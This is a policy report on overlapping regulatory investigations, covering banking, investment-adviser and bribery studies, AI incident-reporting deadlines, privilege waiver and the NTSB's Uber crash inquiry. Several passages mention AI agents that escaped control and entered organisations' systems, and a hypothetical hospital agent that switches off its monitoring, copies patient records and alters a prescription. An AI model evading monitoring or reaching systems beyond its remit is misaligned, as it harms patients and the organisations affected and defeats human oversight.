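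The rotation solves this problem because federal and state examiners take turns on a fixed schedule, whether or not a bank is in trouble, and the bank cannot put off a federal examination until a better year. If the same bank's rating tends to get worse in federal turns and better in state turns, across thousands of examinations, the examiner must be the cause. The result applies mainly to healthy banks, since only those rated 1 or 2 take part in the rotation.

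In the 2013 version of their article, Agarwal and colleagues attribute 62% of all downgrades to federal examiners and 38% to state examiners. Federal examiners made 69% of the downgrades to a rating of 3 or worse, but only 45% of the upgrades. The gap was widest in the score for management, which depends most on the examiner's judgement.

During federal periods the banks also reported more overdue loans, more capital and lower profits, while their lending grew as fast as before. Agarwal and colleagues think federal examiners made banks acknowledge losses and correct problems. This is some of the best statistical evidence that a tougher regulator brings out more information. It also shows the limits of predictable visits, because banks started adjusting some of these figures in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived.

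Comparing the supervisors as they rotate does not show what happens when both examine a bank at once. To study that, Agarwal and colleagues looked at the two years before and after each bank's rotation began, and compared these banks with similar ones whose supervision had not changed. Once the supervisors took turns, the banks received more lenient ratings and reported fewer bad loans.

This could mean that two supervisors working together catch more problems than two that alternate. But the banks also started to see federal examiners half as often, which could explain the whole change. Agarwal and colleagues favour the second explanation, assuming that the stricter supervisor's opinion had prevailed when both were present and that the rotation weakened its control. No group of state banks was moved from two supervisors to the federal one alone, so the data cannot show which explanation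 is right.

The study also examined whether a mild supervisor and a strict one might complement each other, and the evidence is against this. State examiners tended to raise ratings that federal examiners had lowered. They were most lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when banks probably needed the closest attention. A one-standard-deviation rise in a state's unemployment rate (roughly, a typical difference from the average) widened the gap between federal and state ratings by about half. States that spent less on training examiners were more lenient. The study found no sign that examiners were going easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

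Leniency may have delayed action against failing banks. A bank was 40% more likely to end up on the regulators' list of problem banks when the gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation larger. States with larger gaps also had more bank failures and attracted more new banks, which is consistent with forum shopping. Agarwal and colleagues caution against reading these links as causal, because a fixed schedule determined each bank's examiner but nothing comparable determined which states had lenient regulators.

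These results give more reason to worry about lead authorities than about American attorneys general. A state banking department had reason to protect local jobs, and the GDPR often puts a large technology company under the regulator of a country that benefits from hosting it. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that Europe's banking rules should let a more distant regulator step in, especially in hard times and with large banks. The European Data Protection Board can intervene in a similar way through a binding vote, as it did when it made Ireland raise WhatsApp's fine. California is OpenAI's home state, but it was the first to sue the company over the escaped agents.

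### Investment advisers who changed regulators

The Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, moved oversight of investment advisory firms managing between $25 million and $100 million from the SEC to state regulators at the start of 2012. The firms' legal duties to their clients did not change. Congress moved oversight to free SEC staff to supervise hedge funds and similar businesses, not in response to the quality of these advisers.

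*Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar, 2019) compares 2,089 firms that moved out of SEC oversight with 4,683 that stayed. The data cover nearly 90,000 individual advisers from 2009 to 2014. In an average year, clients complained about 1.07% of the advisers. After the move, the rate at the transferred firms rose by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points relative to the others, or 30% to 40% of the average. Complaints were becoming rarer overall in those years, so the transferred firms' own rate did not necessarily rise.

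More complaints could mean worse advice, or they could mean that state regulators were better at helping clients spot misconduct. Charoenwong and colleagues found that complaints rose most in states whose regulators had the fewest resources, and among advisers based far from the regulator's office. If better help from regulators had caused the rise, it would have been smallest in those groups. The rise also came mostly from firms with less sophisticated clients, who were unlikely to have noticed the change and started watching their advisers more closely.

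Charoenwong and colleagues acknowledge that the reform also changed the SEC's workload, so the firms that stayed under the SEC are not a perfect comparison group, and the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

The study is often relevant to arguments about overlap, but it measures what happened when one regulator replaced another. Supporters of federal preemption could cite it as evidence that states regulate badly, but the differences between states suggest that money and staff mattered more than the level of government. Handing AI cases to a federal agency with few technical experts might therefore make oversight worse.

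Charoenwong and colleagues also found that 60% of the regulators' actions against advisers followed complaints from clients. AI regulators may get fewer such warnings, because the people and organisations harmed often do not know it. OpenAI had to tell dozens of organisations that its agents had entered their systems.

### What overlapping rules cost

To measure how far American agencies regulate the same subjects, Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, used the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Federal agencies publish their draft rules, final rules and many other notices there. Software sorted the text into 100 topics, such as endangered species and health insurance, and the researchers calculated each agency's share of the words on each topic. They then squared the shares, added them up and subtracted the total from 1:

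fragmentation = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

A topic scores 0 if a single agency wrote everything on it. If one agency wrote 95% and another 5%, the score is 1 − (0.9025 + 0.0025), or 0.095. Ten agencies with equal shares give a score of 0.9. Each company's score is the average across topics, weighted by how much of its annual report covers each topic.

In a 2022 draft, Kalmenovitz and colleagues estimate that in the year after a company's score rises by one standard deviation, its overheads rise by 0.038 standard deviations, its productivity falls by 0.032, and its return on assets falls by up to 0.05. These effects are small. If companies' returns follow a bell curve, a fall of 0.05 would move the median company to about the 48th percentile. Companies whose scores rise also see slower growth in sales and assets, and fewer new competitors enter their industries. The published version adds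 that small firms become more likely to leave.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues compared each company with itself over time and with others in its industry. They also accounted for the total amount of regulation, so their result does not simply show that heavily regulated firms have higher costs. But unlike the banking study, which used a rotation schedule that firms could not influence, this study has no outside source of variation. A change in a company's business could both bring in more agencies and raise its costs. The researchers tried to rule this out by excluding firms that had changed industry or grown or shrunk sharply, and the results held.

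Two agencies can burden a company by asking for the same thing twice or by asking for incompatible things. In the researchers' example, one agency wants pollution figures in metric units and the other in imperial units. To separate these burdens, the researchers looked at firms whose main topics were mostly covered by documents that agencies wrote together, since agencies that write together should seldom contradict each other. The estimated effect on overheads was about a fifth lower for these firms (0.432) than for the others (0.545).

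Kalmenovitz and colleagues conclude that inconsistency costs more than duplication. The figures support the idea that cooperation helps, but most of the cost remained even where agencies wrote documents together. Inconsistency may account for part of the remaining cost, because the agencies also published separate documents on those topics.

Kalmenovitz and colleagues measured what fragmentation costs firms but not whether it prevents accidents or fraud, and they say their findings do not settle whether federal regulation works. They found that companies spent less on lobbying when more agencies shared a topic. They think lobbying is less worthwhile when a company cannot tell which agency to persuade, which fits the old argument that dividing power makes regulators harder to capture.

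The measure leaves out state laws, foreign laws and secret investigations, which make up most of what OpenAI faces. Conflicting requirements could be costly for an AI developer, for instance if two governments defined a reportable incident differently. That would be a reason to align the definitions, but not to stop one of the governments from investigating.

Other researchers have studied whether one agency's work affects another's. *Spillovers from Regulatory Fragmentation* (2024) reports that American listed companies with more fragmented regulation pay higher effective tax rates. A company may take fewer risks with its taxes when more officials examine its affairs, or it may have less time for tax planning.

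CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Effects of Regulatory Fragmentation on Takeover Targets* describes research suggesting that buyers find companies subject to fragmented regulation harder to value and are more likely to abandon the deal. This opacity seems to come from uncertainty about what regulators will require. The finding does not show that companies hide information from one regulator for fear of another.

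Research on foreign bribery suggests that a second law can change companies' behaviour. The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) already prohibited American companies from bribing foreign officials when Britain's Bribery Act of 2010 extended to some of them. Sanseverino's *The Impact of Anticorruption Laws* found that the companies covered by the British law reduced their business in highly corrupt countries, compared with American companies it did not cover. The effect was stronger for companies with a greater risk of enforcement.

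So a second country's law affected conduct that the first country had banned decades earlier, probably because it made punishment more likely or more expensive. But doing less business in a corrupt country does not necessarily mean paying fewer bribes, and some of the lost business may have been honest.

### Bribery penalties and the problem of selection

The closest statistics on overlapping investigations also come from bribery cases. Choi and Davis (2014), in *Foreign Affairs and Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act*, studied American cases resolved between 2004 and 2011. They found that the Justice Department and the SEC imposed larger penalties when a foreign authority had also investigated or punished the company. They had considered that American officials might instead reduce a penalty because another country had already imposed one.

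Evidence from foreign authorities may have strengthened the American cases. Consistent with this, Choi and Davis found that total American penalties were higher against companies from countries that had cooperation agreements with the United States. *The Rise of Global FCPA Settlements* also describes American authorities as more receptive to foreign help when it brings information and evidence. They are seldom willing to leave a case to another country, because they fear that firms would race to settle with the most lenient enforcer.

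The other explanation is selection. A company that bribes ministers in ten countries is likely to attract more authorities than one that bribes a single customs officer, and to pay larger penalties regardless of who investigates. Choi and Davis found that penalties rose with the seriousness and extent of the bribery.

An invented example shows how much selection can distort a comparison. Suppose 100 companies break the law, 20 of them seriously. A serious case ends in a $100 million penalty after five years and a minor one in a $10 million penalty after one year, however many authorities take part. Several authorities take part in three-quarters of the serious cases but only a tenth of the minor ones.

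| | Several authorities | One authority |
|---|---|---|
| Serious cases | 15 | 5 |
| Minor cases | 8 | 72 |
| Average penalty | $69 million | $16 million |
| Average length | 3.6 years | 1.3 years |

By construction, the number of authorities affects neither the size of the penalty nor the length of the case. Cases with several authorities produced penalties four times as large and took almost three times as long, but it would be wrong to credit overlap for the larger penalties or blame it for the longer cases.

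A researcher who could identify the serious cases would compare them only with each other and find no difference. This is difficult in practice because records may show the size of a bribe or the number of people affected by a leak, but prosecutors also know things that never become public, such as how a manager behaved in an interview.

Authorities often join a case after someone else has found the evidence. Most of Facebook's regulators acted only after newspapers had published Christopher Wylie's account. The strength of the evidence therefore helps determine how many authorities investigate, so simply counting authorities would make it look as if the extra ones had produced the evidence.

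Even a well-measured increase in penalties could simply mean that several regulators punished the same conduct. Researchers would learn more by recording which authority first found each important fact, but they would have to do this for many cases, including those with only one investigator.

### Finding a fair comparison for AI cases

To isolate the effect of overlap, researchers need cases where something other than seriousness determines how many authorities investigate. For banks, the calendar determined that number. Having a European base also affects the number for an AI company, because it gives the company a lead authority, but companies choose where and when to open one. OpenAI's switch to its Irish subsidiary in February 2024 ended several national inquiries, but one company's experience cannot show what usually happens.

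Average case lengths would probably make the GDPR's one-stop shop look slow, because the cross-border cases it handles often concern the largest companies, affect people in many countries and lead to long appeals. Such cases might be slow under any system. The new EU deadlines for lead authorities, which apply from April 2027, could allow a better test. In a design similar to the study of investment advisers, researchers could compare similar cases before and after the change, and use cases without a lead authority, like Clearview's, to check whether privacy investigations were getting faster anyway. This would show whether deadlines speed up a lead authority, but not whether having one is better than having several independent regulators.

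A harder problem is that only a few companies build the most capable AI models. Charoenwong and colleagues needed tens of thousands of advisers to study complaints that affected about one adviser in a hundred each year. Suppose there are a dozen such AI companies, each with a 10% chance of a serious incident in any year. Two or more would have an incident in about a third of years by chance alone, so a single bad year could not show that a change of regulator had raised the risk.

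Smaller incidents are more common, but the number recorded depends on how hard each company looks for them. Charoenwong and colleagues could address this kind of ambiguity because clients filed the complaints and the quality of regulators varied between states. For AI agents, the nearest equivalent to those complaints would be reports from the organisations whose systems the agents entered.

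## How authorities coordinate investigations of the same firm

Researchers cannot yet measure whether overlapping AI investigations help, but authorities already try to reduce the obvious burdens, such as duplicate reports and stacked penalties. EU law sometimes requires them to coordinate, through the GDPR's one-stop shop and competition authorities' duty to consult privacy regulators. Elsewhere, coordination mostly depends on policies and agreements that an authority can decline to follow.

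### One incident and seven reports

Suppose an Italian hospital manages appointments with an AI agent that a large American developer built and runs on its own servers. At 9 a.m. on a Monday in March 2027, the developer's engineers discover that the agent has switched off the software monitoring it, entered the hospital's medication system and copied patient records to an outside server. It has also changed a prescription, and a patient is in intensive care. The developer phones the hospital at 10 a.m.

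| Deadline | Who reports | To whom | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday, 9 a.m. | Developer | Police or another suitable authority | California and New York law, if lives are still at risk |
| Tuesday, 10 a.m. | Hospital | Italy's cybersecurity agency | NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for essential services (early warning) |
| Thursday, 9 a.m. | Developer | New York's Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act |
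| Thursday, 10 a.m. | Hospital | Garante, and the cybersecurity agency again | GDPR, and NIS2 (fuller report) |
| Saturday | Developer | EU AI Office | Code of practice under the AI Act |
| Tuesday of the third week | Developer | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53 |

The developer has four reports to make and the hospital three. The hospital files the GDPR report because it decides how its patients' data are used. The developer only handles the data on the hospital's behalf, so the GDPR requires it to alert the hospital without undue delay.

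The two American laws are similar but set different deadlines. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows 15 days from the discovery of a critical safety incident. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. According to IRMI, which publishes on insurance and risk, the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. If New York's regulators follow California in counting a loss of control only when it hurts someone, and the doctors need until Wednesday to link the patient's collapse to the altered prescription, the developer could argue that the 72 hours start on Wednesday.

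The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay" but gives no number of days. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) supplies the numbers for companies that have signed it:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach
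- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to someone's health

The first report can leave out the root cause. The developer must then send an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It must also keep its incident records for at least five years, which would help an investigator who starts late.

Article 73 of the AI Act sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems. The European Commission's draft guidance (2025) treats the two duties separately, so a developer whose model runs inside a high-risk medical system may eventually have to consider both.

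All these deadlines start when someone at the company learns about the incident. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face from the victim. A developer that monitors its agents badly will discover incidents later and can report them later without missing a deadline. Under New York's "reasonable belief" wording, at least, a company that has the facts can't delay the deadline by putting off the conclusion.

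The reports also differ in content. California asks for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally, all of which could fit in a paragraph. The EU code calls for the chain of events, the victims, the model's role and the company's response, and later for the inputs and failed safeguards behind the model's behaviour.

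California and New York exempt incident reports from their public-records laws, but nothing in California's SB 53 stops the state's attorney general from using a report against the company that filed it. The European Commission says a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal doubts, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, whether that principle will hold in practice. A report may therefore help to prove an offence even if filing it does not count as admitting one.

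### A single report for every authority

The European Commission proposed a partial solution in November 2025, in a package separate from the AI Act amendments that have already become law. Companies would file one report through a single entry point. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* calls this principle "report once, share many". ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run the platform, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The hospital in the example could then file one report instead of reporting separately to the Garante and the national cybersecurity agency.

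The developer would gain less, because the AI Act is not among the laws listed in Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*. In *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), DIGITALEUROPE, the technology industry's lobby group, asks legislators to add the Act.

In October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed that each member state should have its own entry point instead of the central platform, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position. National portals would spare an Italian hospital some work, but a company with customers in 20 countries might still have to use several unless governments also agree on who forwards what.

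The Commission's proposal would also extend the GDPR deadline from 72 to 96 hours and require a report only when a leak poses a high risk to people, according to Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package*. The EU's data protection authorities supported both changes in February 2026 (Bright Defense's *EU Digital Omnibus Seeks 96-Hour GDPR Breach Deadline*). Regulators would receive fewer trivial reports, but they would also miss some that turn out to matter. Under the new threshold, OpenAI might have argued that the ChatGPT leak of March 2023, which mostly exposed conversation titles, did not need to be reported because it did not pose a high risk.

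California and New York each let a state office designate a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's own. A developer that follows the designated rule then counts as complying with the state law. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) finds similar provisions in Illinois. The firm thinks these provisions may also make courts less likely to find that a future federal law overrides the state laws. New York still requires developers to send it a copy of each report when they send it to the federal authorities.

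The provisions take effect only once there is a suitable federal rule, and they do not recognise another state's report or a European one. The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) argues that New York and California regulate much the same risks separately, which adds friction. The criticism is fair about deadlines, because a developer that must file in New York by Thursday gets little benefit from California's extra 12 days. The two states could adopt the same deadline without losing anything.

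A common reporting form is harder to justify if every authority relies on it alone. Cruise's account to one agency could be checked because another agency had received different information. A common form would need to leave each authority free to ask its own questions afterwards.

States also need a way to share reports. California may send them to its own agencies and the federal government, and New York may send them to other governmental bodies at its discretion. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states use a secure platform that financial regulators already have. Within New York, the Department of Financial Services receives the reports, and the attorney general, who announced a new AI enforcement unit in November 2026, brings the lawsuits (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce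 RAISE Act*, 2026).

### Passing evidence from civil to criminal investigators

Once authorities have opened cases, they often share documents under a memorandum of understanding, a written agreement about what each may request and must keep confidential. The British and Australian privacy regulators used one when they investigated Clearview together. A memorandum rarely obliges anyone to help, and it cannot override a secrecy law. It also gives an authority no powers that it lacks at home. Germany's financial regulator, for example, could not arrange the Volkswagen interviews that the SEC wanted.

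In the United States, the Constitution limits how far a civil investigator may gather evidence for a prosecutor. The leading case is *United States v. Kordel* (1970). The Food and Drug Administration had asked a court to seize two products made by Detroit Vital Foods, and sent the company written questions in that civil case. It had also told the company that it was considering prosecution. The company asked the court to postpone the questions, but the court refused, and a vice-president answered them. He and the company's president were later convicted, but an appeals court overturned the convictions because the government had used the civil case to obtain the answers.

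The Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that the vice-president could have refused to answer to avoid incriminating himself, but had not done so. A company has no such right, so it has to find somebody who can answer without that risk. The Court also said that forcing agencies to choose between a civil case and a criminal one would "stultify enforcement of federal law". But it distinguished cases in which the government brings a civil case solely to collect evidence for a prosecution, or fails to tell the defendant that it is considering one.

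Lower courts have applied those exceptions narrowly. In 2005 a federal judge in Alabama excluded the testimony that Richard Scrushy, the former head of the hospital company HealthSouth, had given to the SEC, because prosecutors had quietly influenced where the SEC questioned him and what it asked. In *United States v. Stringer* (2008), an appeals court revived a prosecution even though SEC staff had hidden the prosecutors' role, because the SEC's standard form had warned the defendants that prosecutors might receive their evidence and the staff had not lied to them.

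Agencies can run civil and criminal cases side by side if the civil case is genuine and they give the usual warning that evidence may be shared with prosecutors. If the FTC questions an AI executive under oath, prosecutors may read the transcript. Prosecutors can't share evidence as easily with civil regulators, because grand jury material is secret. In *United States v. Sells Engineering* (1983), the Supreme Court held that even the Justice Department's own civil lawyers need a court order to use it. A civil regulator may therefore spend months looking for documents that prosecutors already have.

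### Why firms hesitate to share their lawyers' findings

After a serious failure, a company often pays a law firm to find out what happened. The firm's report may be the best account available, because the lawyers can read every message and interview the staff. The report is normally privileged, but if the company shows it to one agency, most courts treat the privilege as waived for everyone else.

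A firm that shares its lawyers' findings with regulators may have to give them to its opponents in court too. The engineering company Westinghouse hired lawyers to investigate claims that it had bribed officials to win a contract for a nuclear power plant in the Philippines, and it shared their findings with the SEC and the Justice Department. The Philippine government was suing Westinghouse over the same contract, and in 1991 a federal appeals court decided that the company had given up its right to withhold the findings. Qwest, a telephone company, tried to avoid that result by giving the two agencies more than 220,000 pages under written confidentiality agreements, but in 2006 another appeals court let its shareholders have the pages too. Only one federal appeals court, in a 1978 case, has clearly accepted selective waiver, the idea that a firm can share protected documents with a regulator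 and still withhold them from others.

The rule discourages companies from sharing frank reports with regulators. Suppose sharing such a report would reduce one agency's penalty against a developer by $20 million, while the developer's customers are suing for $500 million. The company would expect to lose money by sharing the report if doing so raised the customers' chance of winning by more than four percentage points. When several agencies are investigating, the company also has more requests to refuse, and more people might pass the report on. Its lawyers may brief an agency orally instead, because privilege covers communications between lawyers and clients, not the underlying facts. But an oral briefing can also forfeit protection. In 2017 a federal magistrate judge in Florida held that a law firm had lost protection for its interview notes by reading summaries of them to the SEC.

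There are still good arguments for the rule against selective waiver. Privilege exists so that clients will speak openly to their lawyers, and a client willing to show the advice to an opponent apparently doesn't need that secrecy. Selective waiver would also let a company use its lawyers' account to persuade a regulator while withholding that account from the people it had harmed. The court in the Qwest case added that companies were already cooperating with investigators without the new protection, which made it hard to justify. The committee that drafts the federal evidence rules considered selective waiver in 2006 and then dropped it.

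The Cruise case supports keeping the rule, though less clearly. If Cruise could have shown its law firm's report to regulators and withheld it from everyone else, it would have had less reason to publish it. But Cruise's staff talked to those lawyers before anyone knew the report would become public, and some might have said less if they had known.

US lawmakers have made one exception for banks, which since 2006 have been able to give privileged documents to their supervisors without losing protection against others. Examiners visit banks regularly and need to see their problems early, but nobody yet examines AI developers this way. English courts go further and generally let any company disclose a privileged document for a limited purpose. A developer could therefore show a privileged report to the British privacy regulator without losing protection in England, but an American judge might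 not respect the limit.

### Finding the cause before assigning blame

In American transport, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents to establish their cause and recommend changes. It cannot fine anyone or change a rule. To protect this role, federal law gives its investigations priority over those of other federal agencies, unless the Attorney General decides, after consulting the board's chair, that somebody may have caused the accident deliberately. The law also bars anyone from using the board's reports in a lawsuit for damages over the accident.

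Under court rulings and the board's own regulations, that second protection covers the board's conclusions about the cause, while its factual records, such as measurements and interview transcripts, remain usable. The companies involved can take part as "parties" by supplying engineers who know the equipment, but they may not send lawyers, and they need permission to release information. In April 2018 the board removed Tesla as a party to a crash investigation after the company published its own version of events.

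The board used this model to investigate the first known death of a pedestrian in a crash with a self-driving test car. At about 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The car was travelling at 39 miles an hour with a safety operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat.

The NTSB published its first findings on 24 May, about two months later, and its final report in November 2019. It used Uber's data to work out what the software had done in the last few seconds. The system first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each change made it discard its record of her previous movement, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. The designers had not allowed for pedestrians outside a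 crosswalk. The system detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left but took no action for one second, because Uber had added a delay to prevent false alarms from triggering hard braking. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while the computer was driving. In simulations Volvo ran for the board, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

Uber knew all this or could have found it in its own files, and it handed over the data without a court fight. The protection against damages claims may have mattered little to that decision, since Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks. Uber also wanted to resume testing, and its engineers also needed the answer.

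Vasquez had told the NTSB's investigators that she was watching the car's display and had not been using her phone. But Tempe police detectives obtained records from the streaming service Hulu showing that a television programme was playing on her account until about the time of the crash. The board named her distraction as the probable cause, with Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. The board's priority over other investigators covers only federal agencies, so it could not have stopped the detectives, and their continued work improved its conclusion.

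The crash also shows how unevenly blame can fall when the fact-finding agency leaves it to others to assign. The NTSB described a chain of decisions at Uber, but only Vasquez, the person in the car, faced a criminal case. A county prosecutor decided in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB finished its investigation, that there was no basis for charging Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of probation.

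A similar body for AI could preserve the model and logs once, work out the cause and give everyone the same factual record. But protecting only the body's conclusions would not reassure a developer whose own messages are the damaging evidence. A slow investigator with priority could also delay the others; the NTSB took 20 months to investigate the Uber crash. An American version would need its own law to reach beyond federal agencies, which matters because state attorneys general have been the first to act against OpenAI.

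### Dividing the penalties

Authorities can also coordinate penalties at the end of a case. The US Justice Department's 2018 policy against "piling on" tells federal prosecutors to coordinate with each other and to consider what a company is paying other federal, state, local or foreign authorities for the same misconduct. NYU's *DOJ Calls Foul On Duplicative Corporate Penalties* quotes factors that may justify a second full penalty, including how egregious the misconduct was, the risk of delay, and whether the company disclosed it in time.

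The Justice Department's 2018 policy remained in place after a change of administration. A June 2025 memo by Matthew Galeotti, then head of the department's Criminal Division, is largely in line with it, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Reaffirms Anti-Piling On Policy* (2025). The memo adds considerations such as where the harm occurred, how much the other authorities helped and whether the company made a genuine effort to settle with all of them together (Mondaq's *New Internal DOJ Guidance on Compensating Victims and Coordinating Corporate Penalties*). The department's manual for prosecutors still contained the policy in April 2026 (*Coordination of Parallel Criminal, Civil, Regulatory, and Administrative Proceedings*).

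Airbus's bribery settlement of January 2020 shows how authorities can plan to divide an investigation. Three years earlier, the French and British authorities had set up a joint investigation team, and they divided between them the countries where Airbus had done business. Airbus paid about €3.6 billion, with €2.1 billion going to France, €984 million to Britain and €526 million to the United States. Because each authority concentrated on part of the conduct, they duplicated less work and fewer penalties.

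Under the policy, prosecutors can easily give credit for a penalty that a company has already paid, but not for one that a foreign regulator may impose four years later. The policy binds only the Justice Department, not the FTC, the states or the European Commission, and companies cannot enforce it in court. It would matter for the AI cases of 2026 only if federal prosecutors got involved, since other authorities are running nearly all the announced investigations.

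### Regulators' forums and multistate groups

Some regulators meet regularly even when they have no shared case. Britain's competition authority, privacy regulator and communications regulator set up the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum in 2020, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) joined the following year. Its members compare plans, publish joint guidance and train staff together. For a year from April 2024 they also ran a shared advice service, where a company with a new AI product could put a question to all four at once.

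The forum has no investigative powers, and each member decides its own cases. Ofcom and the ICO are both members but opened separate inquiries into Grok. Membership probably helps them ask compatible questions, but it cannot merge the cases or give Ofcom powers over the standalone chatbot.

American state attorneys general form more flexible groups. When a company's conduct affects many states, a few offices usually do most of the work and negotiate for everyone, while the others contribute staff or only sign the resulting agreement. This lets a small state join a case it could not afford alone. The company negotiates with one team, but any state can reject the deal, as New Mexico did with Meta's.

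In 2017, hackers stole the data of about 147 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. In July 2019, Equifax settled with the FTC, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and 48 states in a single agreement worth at least $575 million, of which $175 million went to the participating states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico. Indiana and Massachusetts stayed out and settled separately in 2020 for $19.5 million and $18.2 million. Each received several times more per resident than the average participating state, which gives states an incentive to leave joint settlements.

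In Britain, the ICO and the FCA investigated the Equifax breach in parallel. The ICO fined Equifax's British company £500,000 in September 2018, the pre-GDPR maximum, which Facebook also paid. The FCA fined the company £11.2 million in October 2023, six years after the breach and more than two years after the FCA joined the forum.
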